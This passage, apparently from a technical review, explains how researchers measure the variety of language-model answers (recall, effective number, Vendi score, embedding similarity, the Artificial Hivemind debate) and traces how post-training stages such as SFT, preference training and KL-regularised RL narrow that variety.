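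Kirsten and colleagues regard their percentages as upper bounds, because Wikipedia's lists leave out people who would be valid answers. But the percentage for physicists could also be too low, because the prompts asked for a well-known physicist and many of the 1,077 on the list are probably not well known. If only 200 were well known, and those included all 70 that the models named, coverage would be 35%. It is therefore safer to compare the number of different names and the share of answers that give the most common name than to compare the percentages.

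Proofs can be used to test whether models cover different methods, rather than different names. Kirsten and colleagues chose nine theorems with several known proofs and asked each model for ten proofs of each. GPT-5 sorted the proofs by method, without checking whether they were correct. For the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, the models produced only Euclid's proof, one of the 12 on Wikipedia's list. For Fermat's little theorem, another result about primes, the two GPT models most often used a proof from Euler's theorem, while the two Gemini models used induction. A student could find a second method here by switching models, but would have no reason to expect that switching would help.

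The researchers also probed the models by excluding names already given from each new request. Ten rounds of probing produced 7.8 different valid names on average, compared with 2.9 from ten ordinary samples. The gap was often much wider with 100 of each. In a typical case, Gemini 3 Flash's ordinary samples contained about 3% as many names as its probing rounds. The researchers did not probe for proofs, so it is unknown whether the models could have given other methods.

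Probing is meant to give an upper limit on what a model can offer, but it sometimes yields fewer valid answers than ordinary sampling. Qwen 2.5 named 23 valid chemists in 100 ordinary short biographies and only three under probing. The ratio of default to probed answers can therefore look good because the model did poorly under probing, so it should be reported with both counts.

### Claims across many answers

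Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims that models make about a subject, which can be done without a reference set. Their 155 topics included general ones, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries. They gave 200 differently worded prompts on each topic to 27 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from August 2025. Each model answered every prompt once from memory and once with extracts from web pages. This produced 1.7 million responses containing 70 million claims.

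Their score is the effective number of different claims. If p is the share of all claims that belong to a given group of equivalent ones, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the groups. For 100 equally common claims the formula gives 100, and it gives less if a few of them dominate. For Answer A it gives 7.6 if the four repeats concern four different points, and 6.1 if all four repeat the same point.

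A sample misses more of a varied model's claims, which would make the model look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating how complete each sample is. For example, if 300 of 1,000 sampled claims occur only once, roughly 30% of the model's further claims would be new. The researchers then reduce all the models' samples to the same completeness before comparing them.

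Claims became more varied over time in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o. Kirsten and colleagues found no such progress when models had to choose a person. GPT-5.2 gave 2.2 different valid names in ten samples, and GPT-4o gave 2.5. The two results are compatible because Wright and colleagues varied the prompt and counted every claim, while Kirsten and colleagues repeated the same prompt and counted only the main person. A newer model may produce a much wider range of claims about a subject and still repeat the same main example.

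Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The effective number was about 1,129 for small models, 910 for medium-sized ones and 724 for large ones, where "large" means at least 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same statements, but they did not test this. Small models may also score higher because they invent more, as Qwen 2.5's many rejected names suggest, and the score counts an invented claim as much as a correct one. The size comparison excludes OpenAI's models because their sizes are secret, and one of them, GPT-5, was the most varied model of all.

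Every system was less varied than a simple web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic had an effective number of 3,110, against 2,621 for GPT-5, so search was 18.7% more varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's press statement *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the same averages give 15.7% when the comparison is made in that direction. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the result concerns what a whole population might come across, not what one person learns from one search. Giving the models web pages to draw on narrowed the gap, adding about 660 to an average effective number of 940.

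Answers can contain many claims in total and still leave out part of a subject. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers on topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected significantly more of the English articles for five countries, and significantly more of the local-language articles for none.

### Research reports by agents

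An agent that writes a research report has to find its material first, so it can lose recall in the search as well as in the writing. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the search using 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each with a diagram that sorts the papers it covers into categories. Seven agents received only the topic of each survey and had to find the papers themselves. The best agent, o3, found 20.9% of the 3,815 papers the experts had chosen, and 29.3% of the papers it listed were on the experts' list. Four of the seven agents had a recall below 7%.

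When Zhang and colleagues gave three more recent agents a neutral description of each topic, the agents' recall was only slightly higher, at most 25.1%. The gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Their best F1 was 19.7%, below o3's 24.4%.

These scores probably understate how useful the agents' lists were. Each topic has a single expert list, and another expert would have chosen some different papers, so disagreement with the list is weak evidence of a mistake. A relevant paper published after the survey also counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues did not have a second expert search for the papers, so there is no human recall to compare with 21%. Two graduate students did sort the papers from ten of the surveys into categories. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, the students' groupings agreed with each other at 23%, while the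 models' groupings agreed with the experts' at 36% and with one another at 46%.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores the finished report and keeps some of the structure that a flat list loses. Starting from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on roguelike video games, a model chooses links to follow for up to three steps, building a tree of related subjects. Each link becomes an item to check, such as whether the report mentions that the genre is named after the 1980 game *Rogue*. A model then writes a research question on the same material without revealing the items. The benchmark has 144 questions and 44,102 items, or about 306 per question.

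Breadth is the average score over ten main branches of the tree, so a branch with many items counts no more than a branch with few. Depth measures how far the report follows chains of linked facts. It gives more weight to the chains the report develops best and reduces the credit for facts beyond a missing link. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

Claude Opus 5 came first among 16 agents, with 53.1% for breadth, 61.9% for depth and 57.0% overall. The separate breadth and depth scores are most informative when overall scores are close. On a question about the British entertainment mogul Lew Grade, Perplexity's research agent scored 38.8% overall and Grok 4.5 scored 40.3%. Perplexity had 27.3% for breadth and 55.2% for depth, while Grok had 54.5% and 29.8%. Grok's report would probably be better for a reader new to Grade, and Perplexity's for one who already knew the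 outline. Three experts' ratings of 72 reports also agreed better with the structured score (rank correlation 0.75) than with the plain share of items covered (0.51).

Longer reports did not always cover more. Grok 4.5 came second overall with about 1,700 words per report, while Perplexity's agent averaged almost 9,000 words and scored 46.1%. For a given model, though, coverage did change with length. When Huang and colleagues asked for reports of 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max had to cut its reports by nearly half, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 31B, which had been writing about 640 words, wrote more, and its score rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. The score measures only coverage and doesn't penalise errors or padding, so a developer who used it alone would have an incentive to make reports longer.

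For seven models, Huang and colleagues also checked the retrieved material against the same items as the final report. Of the items that the material fully covered, 47% were missing or incomplete in the report. Facts far from the main subject were the most likely to be left out. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the items one link away from the subject and 46% of those three links away. The model had already retrieved these facts, so ignorance can't explain the omissions. Some were surely good editing, since a report has to select, but an agent with this pattern won't gain much from more searching unless it also writes up more of what it finds.

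The harness (the prompts, tools and program around the model) also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.4% in the researchers' own framework and 57.1% in LangChain's Open Deep Research, where it made 134 searches per question instead of 10 and wrote about five times as much. An agent's recall score therefore reflects the whole system and its budget as well as the model.

The reference set affects the scores as much as the agents do. Claude Opus 4.8 built the original trees, questions and items. When Kimi K2.6 rebuilt ten cases, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and Grok 4.5's fell from 51.3% to 37.6%. Claude Opus 5 still led, but its margin shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6. Comparisons between agents on the same reference set are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

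### When a narrow answer is a fault

No single level of recall is right for every answer. A perfect score on *DRBench Pro* would take about 300 facts per report, yet its question on the temperance movement includes an instruction not to list every organisation or figure. One report on the origins of roguelike games lost credit for not explaining that programs can generate huge worlds from a stored number called a seed, though many readers interested in the history of the genre would not have minded the omission.

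Kirsten and colleagues choose not to set a general value for their threshold. They argue that a standard answer is often appropriate, and that narrowness becomes a problem when people want to learn, explore or compare, or when many people receive the same few examples. Euclid's proof is enough for someone who needs to know why there are infinitely many primes, even if ten samples all give that proof. A student who wants techniques to use on other problems would benefit from seeing several proofs.

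Details about the user can also shrink the set of valid answers. A request for a good book has a huge number of valid answers, but far fewer if the user specifies a language, a genre and what they have already read. A grader should remove the books that don't fit from the reference set, or the model will get a lower recall score for following the request.

The right measure depends on how the answer will be used. If a user wants a standard answer, it is enough to measure precision and recall of the few most important facts, with precision measured over the whole answer. A request for a survey calls for weighted recall over the whole reference set. If a model answers the same question for thousands of people, the grader has to pool many answers and count the different valid ones.

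A narrow default also matters less when the user knows there is more to ask for, because a simple request for a different person brings out many more names. But someone who has only ever seen Euclid's proof may not know that others exist. In that case, a model could give the standard answer and add a sentence about the alternatives, which would make them easy to find.

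## Measuring how alike repeated answers are

Nobody can write a complete reference set for metaphors, mottos or short stories, so researchers usually put the same question to a model many times and measure how similar the answers are. This detects repetition but doesn't measure the quality of the answers. At least one common measure of variety gives a perfect score to random words, as Le Bronnec and colleagues point out, so validity always needs a separate check.

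### Similarity between embeddings

The usual tool is an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. If a and b are the embeddings of two answers, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. Two texts whose arrows point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts come out near 0. To get one figure for a set of answers, researchers average the similarity over all pairs.

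Very different sets of answers can have the same average pairwise similarity. If 71 of 100 answers are identical and all remaining pairs have a similarity of 0.6, the average is 0.80. The average is also 0.80 if all 100 answers are mild variations on one another, with a similarity of 0.8 for every pair. The first set may contain 30 different ideas, while the second may contain only one.

Another weakness, described in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), is that the average difference changes less and less as variety grows. Suppose the answers fall into equally common kinds that are completely different from one another. Two answers drawn at random then differ with probability 1/2 for two kinds, 3/4 for four and 7/8 for eight. Going from four kinds to eight doubles the variety but adds only 0.125 to the average difference.

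### The effective number of distinct answers

The effective number, exp(−Σ p ln p), avoids this problem. Wright and colleagues applied it to claims, and it works equally well for whole answers once someone has sorted them into kinds. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, of which eight compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the exponent is 0.64 and the effective number is 1.9. Five river metaphors and five thief metaphors would give 2.0. These effective numbers are almost the same even though only the first set has a dominant answer, so it's worth also reporting the share of the most common answer, which is 80% in the first set and 50% in the second.

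Sorting answers into kinds takes work, and some answers are only partly alike. The Vendi score uses the similarities between answers instead. For n answers, it starts from an n-by-n table of the similarity between every pair. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers that add up to 1, which replace the shares p in the formula. The score is n if the answers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. If similarity is always 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, the score equals the ordinary effective number. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a pair with similarity 0.8 has a score of about 1.4.

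With embeddings, the Vendi score can be much lower than the number of different ideas in a set of answers. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so their similarity is well above zero even when their ideas differ. For example, if ten answers contain ten different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 0.73, the other nine are 0.03 each, and the Vendi score is 3.2 instead of 10. The score is therefore best used to compare sets of the same size, on the same prompt and with the same embedding model.

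Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one thing at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Average distance did well on simulated data, but its rank correlation with the right order fell by about half on real sentences. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, reached 0.88 and the Vendi score 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against using average distance at all. That advice may be too strong for repeated answers, because their sets were large and covered many topics, and average distance did better with one of the other embedding models they tried. The weakness still matters because most published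 figures on repetition are averages.

### Precision and recall between two sets of texts

A third approach compares a model's texts with human ones. Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted it in 2024 from research on image generators, and it has several steps:

1. Draw 4,000 human texts and 4,000 texts from the model.
2. Compute an embedding for each text, and compress the embeddings so that they keep 90% of their variation.
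3. Around each text, draw a ball that just reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. All the balls of one set together form its region.
4. Precision is the share of the model's texts inside the human region, and recall is the share of the human texts inside the model's region.

In a test with news articles, the reference set covered world news and sport. One comparison set lacked variety because it had only world news, and another added business and technology, which were not in the reference. MAUVE, an earlier measure that gives a single number, was almost the same for these two sets, but precision and recall differed between them.

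The tested models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now old. The chat versions had higher precision and lower recall in a test where models continued the first ten words of a web page. Larger models had higher recall. Chat models regained much of their recall when they wrote biographies from a prompt with several examples, which suggests that they could still produce the missing variety.

The method suits large collections better than a handful of answers, because its figures settle only at about 3,000 texts. The figures also depend on the choice of the fourth neighbour, since larger balls push both precision and recall towards 1. An isolated text gets a very large ball, so a few unusual texts can inflate a region. The regions also take little account of how often each kind of answer appears, so a model that used the river metaphor nine times in ten and something different the tenth time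 might still have high recall.

### The evidence for an artificial hivemind

The best-known claims about repetition are based on average similarity. For *Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025, Jiang and colleagues collected Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions and report 25 in detail. Three people checked each question, and a majority considered 89% of them open-ended. Each model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Each token was drawn only from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability, which is common practice but removes some of the rarest continuations.

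For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Pairs drawn at random from the answers to all the questions averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

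Rewording a question made the answers only slightly more varied. Jiang and colleagues reworded 30 of the questions in four ways each and ran them on 42 models. Answers to different wordings had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the same wording. So two users who phrase the same request differently will probably still get similar answers. Questions that people had judged to be more open also brought only slightly more varied answers, with a similarity of 0.80 against 0.84 for less open questions.

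Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described them as forming just two clusters. Time was a river in the larger cluster and a weaver in the smaller one.

### One river and many rarer images

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most newer than those in the original study, for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. They collected 50 answers per model and topic, 9,000 in all, and used the same embedding model. The answers on every topic formed more than two groups. The two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the answers, so they could make the answers look more alike than they were.

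Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed 2,150 of the original answers about time, which came from 43 models and were shared by Jiang and colleagues. The number of clusters depended heavily on the method. Three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the full set. The same methods found 16 to 18, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3 clusters in random subsets of 15 models. Some coarser settings returned exactly two clusters even on the full set. These counts undermine a confident claim that there are two clusters, but they don't establish any other number.

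Reading the answers gives a clearer result. Claude Fable 5, which had not written any of them, recorded what each answer compared time to. In the newer set, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original set, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% an image from weaving. To check the labels, a second instance of the model labeled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first instance's labels. The two agreed on whether an answer used a river for all 100 of the newer answers and 98 of the original ones.

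The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers still varied little. The effective number of images in the newer set was 6.2, and most of that came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors, all written by five of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, a river appeared in 85% and the effective number fell to 1.9, slightly less than two equal clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this concentration, but they argue that the rarer images matter for the remedy, because a model that occasionally produces them may do so more often with a different prompt.

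Answers about time were also unusually repetitive. The most common idea accounted for 68% of a sample of answers about time, 72% of those about change and only 23% of those about nature. A study that tested only time would have made the models look far more repetitive than one that tested only nature.

The choice of measure can reverse how topics rank. Time was the least varied of the 12 topics by average similarity within each model, but the second most varied by effective rank, which counts the directions in which answers depart from their average. Most answers were close to the river metaphor, but the few others differed from it in many ways, so reporting only effective rank would have made a repetitive topic look diverse.

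### Choosing what to compare with

Random pairs of answers, with a similarity of 0.1 or 0.2, are a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air, and any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same question that express different ideas, for example that time is a river and that time is a thief. They separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings for 50 questions and by having Claude Fable 5 name the main idea of each answer for 15 questions.

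| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same question, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question and model, from *Artificial Hivemind* | not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high. Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, so a pair above that threshold does not necessarily share an idea. Similarity is a weak guide to shared ideas overall. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

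After this correction, the original pairs were still above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough and may be too low. *Artificial Hivemind* describes its 61% as a share of pairs, but the chart behind the figure appears to show the share of questions whose average is above 0.8. Averages by question are available for both studies. Under ordinary sampling, the original average was above 0.8 on 79% of questions, compared with 22% (clustering) and 7% (labels) for pairs with different ideas. The models and questions differ somewhat between these figures, but the ratio is higher than two or three.

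The remaining effect is harder to interpret. The corrected baseline contains only pairs of answers with different ideas. Anyone who answers a question often enough will sometimes repeat an idea, so even a varied group of people would exceed this baseline. But models wrote all the answers in it, and if they share a style that makes different ideas sound alike, the baseline is too high and the remaining effect understates how similar the answers are. Determining how much of the similarity is peculiar to models requires answers from people.

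The evidence on sameness between models also needs a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if models never resembled one another, and about 22 if the model made no difference, as in a random draw of 50 answers. Eight is closer to one, but nobody knows what number 25 independent writers would produce.

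Pooling different models added variety in the newer data. Across the 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, which agrees well with the original study. The published figures imply an average of about 0.65 for answers from different models. This is lower than the 0.71 to 0.82 Jiang and colleagues found, perhaps because metaphors allow more freedom than many of their questions did.

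Little of the original data is in dispute. Jiang and colleagues showed that a model's answers to the same question are very similar by this measure, and the same is true of the newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the measure exaggerates how far ideas have converged, and that the best-known example was misdescribed and unusually repetitive. They say they have not resolved whether the hivemind is real.

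*Artificial Hivemind* concedes some of this in its limitations. Jiang and colleagues write that the contrast between a river and a weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some variety in the answers. They also leave open whether the sameness comes from shared training data, memorisation or something else. They still call for solutions in training but, as Schaeffer and colleagues object, give no evidence that any change to training would reduce the sameness.

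### Comparing models with people

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that favours the river may be reproducing a human habit. Neither side of the dispute has human answers to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes about three human answers per prompt. These had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested.

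The relevant gap depends on the question. If a thousand students all use the same model instead of writing for themselves, the relevant comparison is 0.857 with 0.657. If each student uses a different model, it is 0.750 with 0.657, a gap less than half as wide. Neither comparison shows whether one person asked 50 times would give more varied answers than one model, because people remember their earlier answers. The human figure for any single prompt is also uncertain, because it comes from only three people.

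Other studies have had similar results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers on standard creativity tests to be more alike than people's, even after accounting for the structure of the responses. A shared format is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) avoided embeddings by using ratings from 1 to 6 instead of free text. Models generally used the scale less evenly than people did, as measured by the effective number of ratings in use, though two models matched or exceeded human variety when they rated friendly feelings in the role of people from Mexico or Chile. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.47 with people's. If the models were only reproducing human habits, they would be expected to agree with people about as well as with one another.

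### Testing a model for repetition

Someone testing whether a model repeats itself should choose several prompts before seeing any answers. Ten or more would be sensible, given how much the 12 metaphor topics differed. The prompts should resemble what users will ask, because a result for metaphors may not hold for business ideas or hypotheses.

The next step is to read a sample of the answers and label their content. A language model can do most of the labeling if it names the main idea in each answer instead of rating how similar two answers are. Anyone can check a named idea against the text, while a similarity rating depends on the prompt's wording and the choice of judge. A second reader should label some answers without seeing the first labels. How finely to divide the ideas is partly a matter of taste, since an ocean and a tide could count as one image or two, so the same rule should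 apply to every model in a comparison. It is also worth checking whether a coarser rule changes the result.

Answers that list several ideas need a separate counting rule. A user who receives four metaphors in one answer has a choice, even if every other user receives the same four. Counting all four is right for measuring how much each user gets to see, while counting only the first is better when users tend to take the first suggestion. The two counts can differ greatly, as the fall from 6.2 to 1.9 shows.

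Labels also help distinguish a change of style from a change of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, the embedding measures rose clearly, but the number of ideas they counted did not rise significantly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) separates some of the features that a single similarity score combines, including vocabulary, length and paragraph density. If two models' answers differ mainly in length, a difference in their similarity scores may mostly reflect that.

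Embeddings are still useful when there are too many answers to label. The labelled sample then provides a baseline, which is how similar answers to the same prompt are when they have different ideas. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 won't work for every prompt, because this baseline ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 in the test with 50 questions. On a question at the top of that range, even answers with different ideas would count as repetition.

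Human answers are the most valuable addition and the hardest to get. The collector has to make sure that people wrote them, for example by recording the writing process or by using texts that predate chatbots. Ideally, each person answers the same prompt once, at about the same length as the model, and the same reader labels both sets without knowing which is which. The simplest comparison is the share of each set that gives the most common idea. If 80% of a model's answers compare time to a river, the model has added little sameness when 75% of people's answers do too, but a lot when only 30% do.

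## Finding where training narrows the answers

A base model usually gives more varied answers than the assistant made from it, but comparing only these two can't show which stage of post-training narrowed the answers. The usual stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, preference training on pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one, and reinforcement learning (RL). The answers could narrow because the examples come from too few sources, because the judges favour familiar text, or because of the objective that RL maximises.

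### Three lines of training from one base model

The Allen Institute for AI released a copy of its open Olmo 3 models after every training stage, so the stages can be compared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summaries and stories. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning and computed the average distance (one minus the average cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the final answers.

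The copies belong to three lines of training. Think models reason in writing before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through all three stages. RL-Zero models went through only the last stage, RL, starting from the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's distance each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | Preference training | RL | Left at the end |
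|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up almost equally narrow, but they lost variety at different stages. The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. Sampling settings explain little of this drop. The base model was slightly more varied at its own recommended settings, with a distance of 0.37.

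On story prompts, the wording became more varied. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied overall.

### Examples from few sources

SFT raises the probability of each example response, so a model trained on a narrow range of examples learns to write within that range. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million examples for Think. The 2.2 million examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT. Instruct lost less variety than Think at this stage on 13 of the 15 tasks.

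Instruct's developers started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%. Training on the broader examples then restored 24 percentage points, leaving Instruct with a 38% loss. This suggests that later training can partly undo the narrowing from SFT. It doesn't prove that the number of sources was responsible, because the two sets of examples also differed in subject matter and in whether they included reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the narrowing varies with the composition of the data. A cleaner test would train two models on the same prompts, one with answers from two sources and the other with answers from ten.

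Reasoning before answering might also have narrowed Think's answers. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning to check this, diversity changed little on most tasks, but in their figures the distance roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks, for example from 0.16 to 0.32 on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. This conflicts with their report that diversity did not recover on any task. The summaries also got much worse. On TL;DR, the share that a judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

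Language models often write stories that include the name Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand similar stories may be enough to set a model's default story, even when the training set is hundreds of times as large.

### Judges who favour familiar text

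Some judges may prefer an answer because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. If several jokes about coffee are equally good, the model can learn to tell the most conventional one even if judges prefer it only slightly.

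To measure the bias, they needed pairs of answers that were equally good but differed in how typical they were. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token that a base model gave each response. They then estimated how strongly typicality predicted which response people had rated as more helpful.

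The estimated weight, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. As the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below zero to one above, a response's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, roughly from 41% to 59%. The weight was slightly smaller, between 0.46 and 0.49, when estimated from all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

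This is good evidence that typical responses get higher ratings, but some of them may be rated higher because they are better. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a base model may also assign a higher probability to the clearer one. The same problem affects a second test, which covered four more datasets and did not control for correctness. In that test, the preferred response was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

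GPT-4 also shows the bias found in human judges. It labelled one of the four datasets and preferred the more typical response about 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 52% to 56% for people judging a set of summaries. Some of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT judge, so human taste alone can't explain the 23 points that Instruct lost at this stage.

Those 23 points were more than a third of the variety Instruct still had. The losses were largest in predicting the output of code (63 points), summarising news articles (53), and answering TruthfulQA (48), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, preference training increased the distance by 21 points. Think lost only 4 points on average, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that it had little variety left. When both responses in a pair are close to what the model would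 write anyway, training on the pair changes the model less.

Other models show a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The stage responsible in one model family may therefore not be responsible in another. Collecting more preference data of the same kind is unlikely to help, because even a perfect estimate of the judges' preferences would include their typicality bias (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026). The same study found that some models gave more varied answers than the target they were compared with, so narrowing is not inevitable.

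### What reinforcement learning aims for

RL for language models often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model at the start of RL. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

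where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. To find the best π, take the derivative with respect to each π(y) and add a constant λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

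Suppose the reference model gives two answers a 50% probability each, and the first scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the first answer becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, so the split is 88% to 12%. With β at 0.01, the ratio is exp(10), and the second answer appears about once in 22,000 samples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and notes that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero if the reference model gave it a nonzero probability. The paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but a user who samples ten times will almost certainly not see an answer that rare.

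GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes the narrowing, so a better algorithm for reaching the optimum would not prevent it. The paper's project page gives 0.001 as an example of a low β, and at that value the second answer would effectively disappear.

Equal rewards, by contrast, preserve the ratio between two answers. If two proofs are correct and both score 1, the exponential factors cancel. A reference model that used the first proof nine times as often as the second will still do so at the optimum, whatever β is. RL with a simple right-or-wrong score therefore gives no incentive to remove a valid alternative or to make a rare one more common. But a reward model that has learned people's preferences gives slightly different scores to almost every pair of answers, and a low β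 magnifies those differences.

Typicality bias is one source of such differences. If the reward contains α ln π_ref(y) in addition to the answer's real quality, the optimum for equally good answers is proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 for the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, α should therefore be divided by 20. A 60–40 split between two equally good jokes would then become 63–37 at a β of 0.1 and 83–17 at a β of 0.01. Using 0.57 directly would overstate the effect, giving a power of 6.7 and a split of 94–6 at a β of 0.1. Typicality bias can narrow the answers a great deal, but how much depends on the penalty and the length of the answer.

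The direction of the KL penalty also matters. The objective above uses reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's. Suppose a target gives two answers 50% each and a model gives the first one 99.9% of the time. Reverse KL is then 0.685, and it can't exceed 0.693 even if the second answer disappears. Forward KL is 2.8 and grows without limit as the second answer becomes rarer. A model fitted by reverse KL can therefore settle on one good answer ("mode seeking"), while forward KL pushes it to cover them all ("mass covering").

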